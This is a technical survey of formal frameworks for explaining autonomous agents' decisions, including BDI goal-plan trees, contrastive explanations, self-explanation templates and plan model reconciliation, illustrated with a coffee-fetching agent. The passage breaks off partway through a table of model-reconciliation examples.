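# Formal frameworks for explaining the decisions of autonomous agents, and why they remain rare

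## What it means for an agent to explain a decision, and when an account is formal

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software assistants that book travel. People who work alongside these agents, or who answer for them, often want to know why an agent did what it did. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Within this field, a formal framework for explaining an agent's decisions defines exactly what counts as an explanation, so that anyone can check a proposed explanation.

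Such frameworks are uncommon. Most XAI research concerns machine-learning models that turn one input into one output, and Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes the work on autonomous agents as a much smaller body. (BDI agents are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.)

### Agents, policies and plans

Agents differ in how they choose actions. In *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023) call an agent deliberative if it keeps an internal model of the world, predicts what its actions would lead to, and searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that should reach its goal. A reactive agent has no such model and chooses one action at a time in response to its current situation. It follows a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, which a programmer may write by hand or the agent may learn by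 trial and error. Hybrid agents combine the two approaches. The difference matters a good deal for explanation because a planner can keep a record of its goals and the options it rejected, while a learned policy may contain only the mapping.

The following agent is simple enough to put to almost any definition of explanation. It has to fetch coffee, and four yes/no facts matter to it:

- A: Ann, who has a coffee machine, is in her office.
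- C: the agent has its own staff card.
- K: a colleague's staff card is available.
- M: the agent has money.

The agent gets coffee from Ann's office if A holds. If A is false, it gets coffee from the kitchen, where the machine needs a card, provided C or K holds. If A, C and K are all false, it gets coffee from the shop if M holds and otherwise waits. Today A is false and C, K and M are true, so it goes to the kitchen.

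The setting comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022), but the coffee drinker in that paper would rather pay at the shop than drink coffee from the kitchen machine. The example here instead fixes the order as office, kitchen, shop, which makes the rule a small policy over sixteen possible combinations of facts: eight lead to Ann's office, six to the kitchen, one to the shop and one to waiting.

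Explaining a single output of a classifier is comparatively simple. The model computes y = f(x), and the usual explanation scores how much each part of the input x contributed to y. For a model that approves loans, the scores might show how much income and postcode each contributed to the decision. An agent instead produces a trajectory, which *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it took and o is what it then observed. Explaining an agent's decision means explaining why it took a particular action at a particular moment, given the alternatives open to it. To do that, a list of scores must be accompanied by the available actions, the state on which the choice depended, and a way to connect the steps.

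Chaduvula and colleagues tested both sorts of method. On an ordinary classification task, two standard scoring techniques, SHAP and LIME, ranked the inputs stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On runs of agents built from language models, the same techniques identified broad traits associated with success but did not reliably show which constraint the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking the recorded steps against a checklist did so reliably. One fault, in which the agent lost consistent track of the state of its task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since scores computed across many runs were unlikely to pinpoint one fault in one run, and another language model did the checking. But the criticism is common, and *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) also calls methods designed for static, single-step models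 increasingly inadequate for agents.

The coffee agent is a smaller example of the same feature. To get coffee from the kitchen, it has to pick up a card, walk there and operate the machine. An explanation of why it picked up the card has to mention the machine, which the agent has not reached yet.

### Explanation, justification, mechanism and story

Suppose a colleague asks why the agent went to the kitchen. The answer "Ann was out, and I had a card" is an explanation, because it gives the reason the agent went. "Staff are allowed to use the kitchen machine" is instead a justification, a reason why going was right or permitted, whatever led the agent to go.

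Explanation and justification often coincide, which is why people confuse them. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a man who runs red lights and even drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger. This was his reason, and it also justifies his driving by a norm that others accept, that saving a life outranks traffic law. If he would have driven that way anyway because he enjoys speed, his account would still justify the driving but would be false as an explanation of it.

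A printout of the coffee agent's program would accurately describe its mechanism, but it would cover all sixteen combinations and be the same on a day when the agent went to the shop. The listener would still have to work out what mattered today. For neural networks, the corresponding research is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Chaduvula and colleagues note that this research has so far been limited to single inference steps.

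Then there is the plausible story told afterwards: "I went to the kitchen because the coffee there is free." Kitchen coffee is indeed free, and the trip did save money. Yet the rule contains nothing about price. If the shop gave its coffee away too, the agent would still go to the kitchen. (Whoever wrote the rule may have ranked the kitchen above the shop to save money, but that would explain the programmer's decision and not the agent's.)

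An explanation is faithful when it matches how the agent produced the decision. The price story is unfaithful, however reasonable it sounds. Langley rejects "plausible post hoc rationalizations" as explanations and concludes that agents must decide in ways that are transparent to begin with, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes may persuade readers without reflecting what drove the model's choice, and they recommend comparing an agent's report with the actions recorded in its logs.

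### Why-questions, facts and foils

A why-question usually implies an alternative that it leaves unstated. The colleague who asks "why did you go to the kitchen?" may mean "instead of Ann's office" or "instead of the shop". The answer to the first is that Ann was out. The answer to the second is that a card was available and the rule puts the kitchen ahead of the shop; Ann's absence doesn't explain that choice, because it leaves both places open. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms that Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An answer to "why X instead of F?" is a contrastive explanation.

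Most of the writers Miller surveyed hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. A dissenting view is that people also ask plain-fact questions, out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and that answering these requires an unbroken causal chain. On that view, contrastive questions arise mainly when something unexpected happens. The disagreement matters in practice because Lipton argued that contrastive explanations are in general easier to derive than complete ones, since they can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

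Two kinds of question look contrastive but have a different structure. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller distinguishes "why the kitchen rather than the office?" from "why the kitchen today, when it was the office yesterday?" In the first, the fact and the foil exclude each other. In the second, both events took place, in different situations, and the answer has to cite a difference between those situations. Winikoff also distinguishes contrastive questions, which concern something the agent did, from counterfactual questions such as "What would you have done if Ann had been in?", which concern something that did not happen.

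People often leave the foil out, so whoever answers has to guess it. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) support the view that people guess it by working out which alternative stands out once the outcome is known. But in conversations with chatbots, the study suggests, the person asking may need to state the foil outright.

### What "explainable agency" first meant

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gave the demand that agents account for themselves its current name, explainable agency. Its example is a robot that receives instructions, carries out a military mission with little or no interaction, and is then debriefed. Such an agent pursues objectives that take extended activity, draws on background knowledge, and must record its decisions, produce a summary report, and give understandable answers to questions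 about particular choices. Langley and colleagues thought this far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system does.

They asked for four abilities. The agent should explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It should report what it then did, in as much detail as the listener requires. It should explain how it adapted when events departed from the plan, and even discuss what it would have done in other circumstances. It should put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise. They proposed three components to make this possible: a representation of choices and the criteria behind them, an episodic memory that stores those choices as the agent makes them, and a way to retrieve the relevant part when someone asks a question.

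Earlier programs for simulated air combat in 1994 and for small military units in 2004 had recorded their decisions and given reasons on request, but they followed knowledge supplied in advance and did not make their own plans. Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. For evaluation, they looked mainly to human judgement, including ratings of trust and of how clear and suitable the answers are. As a more objective measure, they suggested testing how well people can predict the agent's behaviour after talking to it. Langley later defined explainable agency more briefly, as an agent's ability to provide, on request, the reasons for its activities.

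### Four parts of a formal framework

Neither version settles what makes something a reason. If the coffee agent answers "because I had money", is that one of its reasons for going to the kitchen? It did have money, and its rule does mention money. A formal framework has to decide such cases, and for that it needs four parts:

1. a model of the agent, precise enough to derive what the agent does in a given situation;
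2. a set of questions that the framework covers;
3. an exact condition for when "X explains this decision" is true;
4. a way to check whether a given X meets the condition, or to compute an X that does.

The model may need to cover more than the agent. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which concerns computer-controlled physical systems, lists models of the system, its environment and its requirements, plus an understanding of the person who wants the explanation. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by the questions they answer: what or why, why not or what if, and how to obtain a different outcome. A framework can be formal and cover only one of these.

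Most accounts fall short on the condition and the check. Langley and colleagues specified questions and called for records but gave no condition. Winikoff and colleagues supply all four parts. Their model is a tree of the agent's goals and the ways to achieve them. Their question is "why did you do this action?" A function takes the question, the tree and the recorded sequence of actions and returns a definite set of reasons. An efficient algorithm computes this function.

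Researchers also call any account written in symbols "formal", which is a much weaker standard. The four parts concern explanation as a product that someone can write down and inspect. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that explanation is also a process, in which one party passes on information and the other reasons about it. A framework can have all four parts and still handle that process badly.

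### Model, belief and target

A very general condition of the required kind comes from Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, restate it compactly. The pattern has three ingredients: a model, which describes how the system behaves; a belief, which is background knowledge about the situation; and a target, which is the thing to explain. The listener has a model and beliefs of their own, perhaps incomplete. They need an explanation when the target does not follow from what they have, and the explanation X is whatever must be added to their beliefs so that it does:

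Model, Belief + X ⊨ Target

The sign ⊨ means that the target holds in every situation compatible with the left-hand side. (Fey and colleagues abbreviate the ingredients to M, B and T; the full words avoid a clash with M for money.)

A visitor called Ben knows the coffee agent's rule and knows that C, K and M are true, but not whether Ann is in. If she is in, the agent goes to her office, and if she is out, it goes to the kitchen. The trip to the kitchen therefore doesn't follow from what Ben knows, but it does once "Ann is out" is added, so that is the explanation for him. For someone who knows that Ann is out but knows nothing about the cards, either "it has its own card" or "a colleague's card is available" would explain the trip. "It has money" explains the trip to neither of them, which settles the doubtful case above.

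Suppose instead that Ben wrongly believes Ann is in. Adding "Ann is out" would make his beliefs contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the trip to the shop. For this case, Dominik and Drechsler use a different operation, written ⊕, in which X overwrites the beliefs it conflicts with. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because the listener had assumed a situation with a different outcome.

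Taken alone, the condition is too weak. "The agent went to the kitchen" satisfies it, since any statement follows from itself. So does "Ann is out and it is Tuesday". Even a false statement can satisfy it. On a day when the agent has only its own card, "a colleague's card is available" would still guarantee the trip for a listener who knows that Ann is out. The pattern requires the explainer to derive X from its own model and beliefs, which guards against deliberate invention but not against honest error. Akbari and Drechsler (2026), in *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, similarly argue that any explanation derived from a model can be highly faithful to the model while the model fails to match the real system. They add that Fey and colleagues reported no experimental evaluation.

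So the pattern is better seen as a template, and whether it yields a formal framework depends on how someone fills it in. Dominik and Drechsler fill it in for a processor whose specification consists of short scenarios. In their example, a program tries to write to memory addresses 0, 12, 24 and 34, and only the last attempt causes an error. Their procedure finds the scenario that best matches the event and returns its condition: this instruction needs an address divisible by four, and 34 leaves a remainder of 2.

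*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) gives a version closer to autonomous agents. In its example, a wind turbine overrides a command from the wind park and adjusts its blades because of local conditions. The paper represents the turbine and the park's model of the turbine as two Mealy machines, which are simple automata whose output depends on the current state and input. Both machines should end in the same state. If this is impossible, the explanation is a minimal set of the turbine's assumptions, such as those about wind speed, whose removal would make it possible. A constraint solver performs these checks.

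In the coffee example, Ben expected to find the agent at Ann's office, which is impossible given all four of today's facts. Removing "Ann is out" makes it possible, but removing any or all of the other three does not. The explanation is therefore "Ann is out", and because it must be minimal, it cannot include Tuesday. The account has all four parts. The algorithm is a little looser than the definition, because it removes conflicting assumptions one at a time, in an order set by weights, and can return a larger set than necessary.

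### A definition that rests on understanding

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) merges several earlier definitions into one that uses symbols but provides no way to check whether something meets it. Leue and colleagues propose that an explanation E is a piece of information I that contributes to a representative R of a target group G understanding a matter X, in a context C and with a goal θ. The definition depends on understanding, the one element without a symbol. They acknowledge that no uniform definition of understanding exists, and adopt the condition that a person understands something if and only if they have one or several "understanding-related abilities". This leaves the problem of defining those abilities.

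We cannot tell from the agent's rule and the day's facts whether "Ann is out" explains the trip to the kitchen under this definition. We would have to tell a representative colleague and test whether their understanding improved, but the definition does not supply a test. The story about free coffee might improve their understanding just as much. Leue and colleagues saw this danger, and their revised definition requires that the information be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding. Requiring correctness is an improvement, but a correct statement may not give the reason for the trip. For example, it is provably correct that the agent had money. Leue and colleagues also do not say how to measure the contribution to understanding.

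This choice is defensible. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) uses a similar definition, in which an explanation is whatever makes the listener understand. The report aims for a general conceptual framework and states that technical definitions must fill it in for each application. It also has good reason to include the listener, since a message log that is a perfect explanation for an engineer is useless to the average driver.

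Mathematical notation does not by itself make an account testable. Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (2020), give every object a degree of interpretability between 0 and 1 for each observer, and define explaining as turning an object into one with a higher degree. They add that nobody needs to be able to observe or measure the degree, because only the ordering matters. But without access to the two degrees, we generally can't tell which is higher. Anyone can test the framework's fidelity condition, which requires a simpler model that stands in for the original to perform almost identically to it on a chosen set of inputs.

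## Explanations from an agent's beliefs, goals and preferences

The definition by Winikoff and colleagues applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. It derives the reasons for an action from a tree of the agent's goals and a record of what the agent did. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, though they may be false. Desires are states it would like to bring about, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, which must be consistent.

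*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle that a BDI agent runs. The agent revises its beliefs to fit new information from its sensors, generates desires that make sense in the new situation, filters them down to intentions and carries out the plans for those intentions. In most BDI systems, a programmer, not the agent, writes these plans in advance. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition under which the agent may use it and a body of steps.

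### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows all of these plans at once. Each leaf is an action, with a precondition that must hold beforehand and a postcondition that the action brings about. Every other node is a goal with one or more children. Winikoff distinguishes five types of goal node:

- *all*: the agent does every child, in any order.
- *seq*: the agent does every child in the given order.
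- *one*: the agent chooses one child whose condition holds.
- *sone*: the agent goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds.
- *xone*: the agent chooses one child, and the conditions never allow more than one.

The top node of the coffee agent's tree is the goal "get coffee", a *one* node with three children. The agent may use Ann's office if she is in, the kitchen if a staff card is available, or the shop if the agent has money. Kitchen coffee is a *seq* node whose children are "get a card", "walk to the kitchen" and "operate the machine". "Get a card" is another *one* node, with the agent's own card and a colleague's as its children. The agent prefers the office to the kitchen, the kitchen to the shop, and its own card to a colleague's.

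Winikoff and colleagues chose this model because of how people explain themselves. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate actions by giving three types of reasons: desires, beliefs and valuings, which are positive or negative attitudes to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. A BDI program already contains beliefs and desires. To represent valuings, Winikoff and colleagues added preferences between options, building on *No Pizza for You*, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had BDI agents choose plans based on values.

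A BDI program stores beliefs and goals and uses them to choose, so "it believed Ann was out" describes data that affected the outcome. If a program had no such data, the same sentence would be a figure of speech. This is a stronger argument for the approach than the fact that people explain actions by beliefs and goals, which is no evidence that a machine works that way.

### From the tree to the reasons

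The question "why did you do X?" doesn't arise if X is not among the actions the agent performed. Otherwise the explanation is the set of all the following factors, in Winikoff's 2026 formulation:

- **Desires.** Every goal above X in the tree, except the choice nodes. "I wanted coffee" is left out because "I wanted kitchen coffee" says more.
- **Beliefs about what made X possible.** The preconditions of X and of the actions before it, minus any that an earlier step in the plan brought about, and also the conditions on X and on the goals above it.
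- **Beliefs about excluded options.** At each *one* node above X, the failed condition of every option that was unavailable. At a *sone* node, only options earlier in the order count. At an *xone* node none do, because the condition that held already rules out the rest.
- **Preferences.** At each *one* node above X, every option that was available but not taken, marked as less preferred than the one taken.

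Today Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It picked up its own card, walked to the kitchen and operated the machine. "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors in its answer:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | The goal above the action |
| It had its own card | The precondition of picking up the card |
| A staff card was available | The condition on the kitchen option |
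| Ann was out | The failed condition on the office option |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | The other card was available |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | The shop was available |

The set is complete under the definition but not minimal. If the agent had its own card, then a staff card was available, so the third factor adds nothing to the second.

Money is a more serious difficulty. It appears in the table only indirectly, since the agent could have gone to the shop. When the agent has no money, "it had no money" replaces the preference for the kitchen over the shop in the set, even though the agent would have gone to the kitchen anyway. The definition includes the lack of money because a *one* node does not specify in advance which option the agent would choose. In the original coffee scenario, the preference between the office and the shop depends on circumstances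 such as distance, so the tree alone cannot show that the agent would have rejected an unavailable option had it been available.

A programmer could write the coffee agent's fixed ranking as a *sone* node instead. Explanations would then never include the lack of money, because the shop comes after the kitchen in the order. They would also omit the preference for the kitchen over the shop, because the definition derives preferences only from *one* nodes. Two programs that behave identically in all sixteen situations can therefore have different explanations. That is defensible if explanations should be faithful, since one program compares its options and the other goes down a list. But someone who considers only behaviour when writing a tree may get the explanations wrong.

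The earlier version by Winikoff and colleagues has two more types of factor. The first is preparation, as when the agent picks up the card in order to operate the machine later. The definition includes this factor when the later action needs what the earlier one achieves and can only happen after it. The second is a failed attempt. If Ann leaves for a meeting while the agent is on its way to her office, and the agent then goes to the shop, the explanation includes the failed attempt to use her office. The earlier version can also attach values such as quality, cost and distance to each option, so an explanation can give a reason for the preference itself. "The kitchen is free" would then be faithful if the agent used cost to choose, but the coffee agent does not use cost.

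### Adding a foil

An explanation with six factors is long for a question about a card, and Winikoff shortens it by using the foil in a contrastive question as a filter. If someone asks "why X instead of F?", the filter removes goals above both X and F, along with their conditions, because they do not help explain the difference. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because a person who asks about X presumably found nothing odd before it. The only choices it keeps are those at the point where the paths to X and F divide, or below that point on the path to X.

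If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the explanation needs only two of the six factors. The agent had its own card, and it preferred that card to a colleague's. The explanation leaves out Ann and the shop because the paths divide at "get a card", below the choice of where to go.

The filter removes far fewer factors for other foils. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of setting off for the shop?", the paths divide at the top of the tree and all six factors remain. One is that Ann was out, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. The definition keeps it because at a *one* node it includes every unavailable option, whichever foil the listener named. At a *sone* node it removes options that come before the foil, so Ann's absence would be left out, but that version has no preference to explain why the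 agent chose the kitchen over the shop.

When the listener names no foil, Winikoff considers every valid foil and keeps any factor that remains for at least one of them. Intuitively, a valid foil F is something the agent could have done in place of X but did not. Checking this directly would require searching possible runs, so the definition uses a test on the tree instead. X and F must lie under a common choice node, and each must be a possible first action of its own branch. Picking up a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop are all valid foils for picking up the agent's own card, and together they restore all six factors.

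Oddly, the test yields no explanation for the question a colleague is most likely to ask, "why did you go to the kitchen?" Walking to the kitchen is the second step of its branch, so it has no valid foil, and combining the explanations for no foils gives an empty set. The agent made its choice one step earlier, when it went for a card. An implementation could redirect the question to that step, but the definition doesn't include such a redirection.

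To measure how much contrastive questions shorten explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, a depth of at most five and at most five children per node. These figures were based on an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, a program constructed a run that reached the action and compared the size of the full explanation with that of the contrastive one for each valid foil. Once the full explanation exceeded ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics task.

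Much of this follows from the definition. A full explanation grows with the depth of the tree and with the number of earlier actions, whereas a contrastive one depends mostly on what lies between X and the point where the paths divide. The test is still useful, because it shows that in trees of realistic size that stretch is usually short. It measures only length, however, and cannot detect a factor like Ann's absence that survives the filter without being relevant. (People in Winikoff's own experiment did not consistently prefer the shorter answers.)

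### Fixed patterns and execution logs

Researchers were explaining BDI agents by their goals and beliefs before this definition. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, wanted virtual characters in training simulations to explain themselves, since trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do. Their method extracts reasons from the tree using fixed patterns. The pattern that Winikoff and colleagues later used for comparison gives the goal and the beliefs that enabled the action, as in "I wanted coffee; a card was available." This explanation is short and true, but it omits Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop, so it explains how the agent could go to the kitchen but not why it chose to.

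Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, list the benefit of deriving an explanation directly from the agent's own model as needing nothing else. They list the quality of the explanation as the drawback, but with a question mark. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, later found evidence that the single-factor explanations in some earlier work were too short.

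*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) still uses fixed patterns to generate explanations from logs, at different levels of detail. For developers, it explains each event by the closest goal that belongs to the same intention, using a rule in the style of Harbers and colleagues. For designers, it attributes an action to a new intention, and the intention to a new goal. A level for end users, with explanations in terms of the task itself, is still future work.

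Logs can also show when an alternative became impossible, which a set of factors does not. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari compare the plan the agent used with one that would have produced the foil. They find the conditions that only the second plan requires, then search the log backwards for the last event that made each of them false. If Ann left at ten o'clock, the answer to "why the kitchen instead of Ann's office?" is the log entry at which the agent stopped believing she was in. The method returned the expected events in three small scripted programs.

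The method cannot answer "why the kitchen instead of the shop?" The shop plan requires money, which the agent had, and no event ruled the shop out. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when several plans are usable, the method cannot give the reason for the choice unless the platform has recorded it. The preference factor in Winikoff's definition provides this missing reason, but it relies on an assumption that matters later.

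Two other proposals consider the person receiving the explanation. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, let a person and an agent with different views of what happened reveal their versions to each other step by step. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, address when a robot should explain itself without being asked. For each action, their robot stores a set of actions that the user expects to follow it. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set, so that it won't explain the same step twice. The explanation uses the conditions of the robot's current plans. For example, the coffee agent would explain the staff card only once to a colleague who had only ever seen it go to Ann's office.

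### The ladder of intentions

A listener can ask "why?" again about any of these answers. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) starts from the ladder of intentions, which puts such questions in order. The action is at the bottom, the intentions of the agent's designer are at the top, and each level contains the causes of the level below.

At the lowest level, the coffee agent picked up the card because this was a step in its plan for kitchen coffee. One level up, it followed that plan because it wanted coffee and believed Ann was out. Above that, the listener can ask why it ranks the kitchen ahead of the shop, which the agent can't explain because its programmer set the ranking. A more complicated agent may have a reason for its ranking. Montese describes a self-driving car that intends both to change lanes and to stay safe, and brakes when another vehicle cuts in because it gives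 safety priority.

The ladder therefore shows where an explanation based on the goal-plan tree stops. It organises questions, but each level still needs an exact condition for what makes an answer correct. Montese notes that existing methods for explaining agents by their purposes assume a single goal or pick the most probable one, and she knows of none that handles several intentions at once. Her own work tries to infer an agent's priorities from observed behaviour.

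### An architecture for keeping the evidence

All of these methods depend on records. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot design that guarantees them. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. To answer questions about them, a separate explainer component stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from the data, and which plan the agent selected and why. All information in the robot passes through the agent and the explainer. Other components may communicate directly only if these two receive the same information at the same time.

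The design also covers "why can't you do this?", a question that the goal-plan definition excludes. In the paper's example, a rover inspects drums of radioactive waste, and a safety inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The explainer has the agent try out the instruction without moving. The attempt fails because the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rules allow, and the explainer gives this as the reason. The coffee agent could do the same when asked why it can't get coffee from Ann's office, and find that the condition "Ann is in" fails.

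Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system, and trying out instructions would require changing the agent's reasoning cycle. They say another advantage of BDI agents is that existing software can check every possible run of some agent programs and prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. That belief could still be wrong if the robot's sensors are inaccurate.

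### When a neural network perceives or chooses

Luckcuck and colleagues restrict neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images. Suppose the coffee agent uses one such network to estimate from a camera picture whether Ann is in her office. Ann is at her desk, half hidden behind a monitor, and the network puts the probability that the office is empty at 0.9. The agent comes to believe that Ann is out and goes to the kitchen.

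The explanation contains the same six factors as before. It is faithful, since the agent did go to the kitchen partly because it believed that Ann was out. But Ben can see Ann, and he wants to know why the agent believed she was out. The definition covers questions about actions, and this belief comes from outside the tree.

The explainer component helps to some extent. In the rover example, when the operator asks why the rover avoided a waypoint, the explainer reports that the sensors detected an obstacle and shows a picture of the supposed obstacle for the operator to check. Ben could likewise look at the camera picture, recognise Ann and conclude that the fault lies in the agent's vision and not in its plans, which would help whoever has to repair it. Why the network misread the picture is a separate question that suits the scoring methods made for classifiers.

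Converting a probability into a belief also discards how confident the agent was. The agent may form the same belief at 0.9 as at 0.55, and in both cases the explanation is simply that Ann was out. Agiollo and Omicini call the conversion "non-trivial", because neural networks can be unreliable or too confident, and suggest that agents represent such beliefs with probabilities or in logics that tolerate contradiction. Winikoff's definition treats every condition as either true or false, so it would need revision to accommodate beliefs represented in these ways. Researchers have paid the problem little attention. Agiollo and Omicini survey 98 works on combining machine learning with BDI-style agents, and list only eight on sensing and seven on revising beliefs.

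The problem is worse when the network makes part of the choice. If a network scores the options whose conditions hold and the agent takes the one with the highest score, Winikoff's definition still yields "it preferred the kitchen to the shop", because it infers a preference when the shop was available and the agent did not go there. It would yield the same factor if the agent had tossed a coin. The inference is sound for the coffee agent, whose program contains the ranking, but for a network "preferred" means only that one option scored higher. Attaching values such as cost to the options would supply a plausible reason that the network may never have used.

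A network might instead propose the options. The definition can mention an excluded option only if it is in the tree, so the explanation omits any alternative that the network never proposed. Agiollo and Omicini found no work on using machine learning explicitly for this step, though they observe that many recent agents do it implicitly inside one large model. Learned plans are less of a problem. Luckcuck and colleagues expect their design to work with them as long as both the agent and the explainer can read the stored plans.

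A BDI agent can still explain part of its decision if the learned component only advises and the agent decides. Agiollo and Omicini describe a system by Montagna and colleagues in which a learned model suggests actions, each suggestion enters the agent as a belief, and the agent decides whether to follow it or to rely on rules from human experts. If the coffee agent worked like this, it could truthfully explain a trip to the shop by saying that the model had recommended it and none of the agent's rules overrode the recommendation. Anyone who wanted to know why the model recommended the shop would have to examine the model.

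## Explaining plans by correcting the listener's model

Most BDI agents choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance. In automated planning, a program called a planner builds the plan itself. It starts from a model of the task, which lists the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in a goal-plan tree, and also a cost. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

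Because no person wrote the plan, the reasons for it were never recorded, and explaining it means recovering them from the model. Formal accounts differ on what counts as a reason. It might be a step's contribution to the goal, a fact the listener has wrong, or the extra cost of doing something else.

### Proving that each step serves the goal

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, explain a step by proving that the plan needs it. (Their "hybrid" plans combine two planning methods and have nothing to do with the hybrid systems discussed below.) They describe the plan in logic, with statements such as CR(s, p, s′), which means that step s brings about a condition p that step s′ requires. A step is then necessary if any of these holds:

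- It brings about part of the goal.
- It brings about a precondition of another necessary step.
- The original task description already contained it.
- It came from breaking a larger, necessary task into parts.

An explanation is a proof from these rules that the step is necessary, which anyone can check line by line. The coffee agent's goal is to have coffee, and operating the machine produces coffee, so operating the machine is necessary. That requires a card, and picking up the card provides one, so picking up the card is necessary too.

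Other rules explain the order of the steps. The agent picks up the card first because using the machine requires it. If the agent also has to return the card, it must do so after using the machine, because returning it earlier would undo a condition for using the machine.

Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a plan for a smartphone assistant, with 26 actions and 21 larger tasks. In two seconds per step, it found between 1 and 8,147 proofs for each, averaging 961. Proofs are therefore easy to find but hard to choose between. Some sound proofs make odd answers, including one that gives attaching a picture to an email as the reason for sending the picture. Extra rules can restate such details as a broader goal, in this case getting the picture to another person, but the researchers left the choice among proofs to future user studies.

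They also point out that "necessary" means only that this plan would fail without the step. Another plan might not need it. The coffee agent could go to the shop without a card, so the proof shows why an agent going to the kitchen picks up a card, but not why it chose the kitchen over the shop.

### Correcting what the listener believes

A proof of this kind uses only the planner's own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such explanations soliloquies, because the listener may have a different model in which the plan makes no sense. They propose model reconciliation, in which the agent corrects the listener's model until the plan is optimal in it.

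To apply it to the coffee agent, we need costs. Coffee costs 4 from Ann's office, 6 from the kitchen and 5 from the shop, plus another 4 if the shop has a queue. Today Ann is out and there is a queue, so the kitchen at 6 beats the shop at 9. (With a queue, these costs give the same order as the agent's rule. Without one, a planner would prefer the shop to the kitchen.)

Ben agrees about the kitchen, but he thinks Ann is in, the shop costs 9 and it has no queue. In his model the best choice is the office, at a cost of 4, so the trip to the kitchen looks like a mistake.

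Let C(π, Ben) be the cost of the agent's plan π in Ben's model, and C\*(Ben) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Here they are 6 and 4. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which changes one feature of Ben's model to match the agent's, and Ben + E is his model afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation:

- **Complete:** the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so C(π, Ben + E) = C\*(Ben + E).
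- **Monotonic:** the plan is optimal in the corrected model and stays optimal whichever of the remaining errors Ben later corrects. In symbols, C(π, Ben + E′) = C\*(Ben + E′) for every set of corrections E′ that contains E.
- **Minimally complete:** no complete explanation has fewer corrections.
- **Minimally monotonic:** no monotonic explanation has fewer corrections.

Ben has three errors. As long as he thinks Ann is in, the office beats the kitchen, so every complete explanation has to mention her absence. That leaves four candidates:

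| What Ben learns | Kitchen | Shop | Is the kitchen cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is out | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Ann is out, and the shop costs 5 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Ann is out, and the shop has a queue | 6 | 13 | Yes |
| All three | 6 | 9 | Yes |

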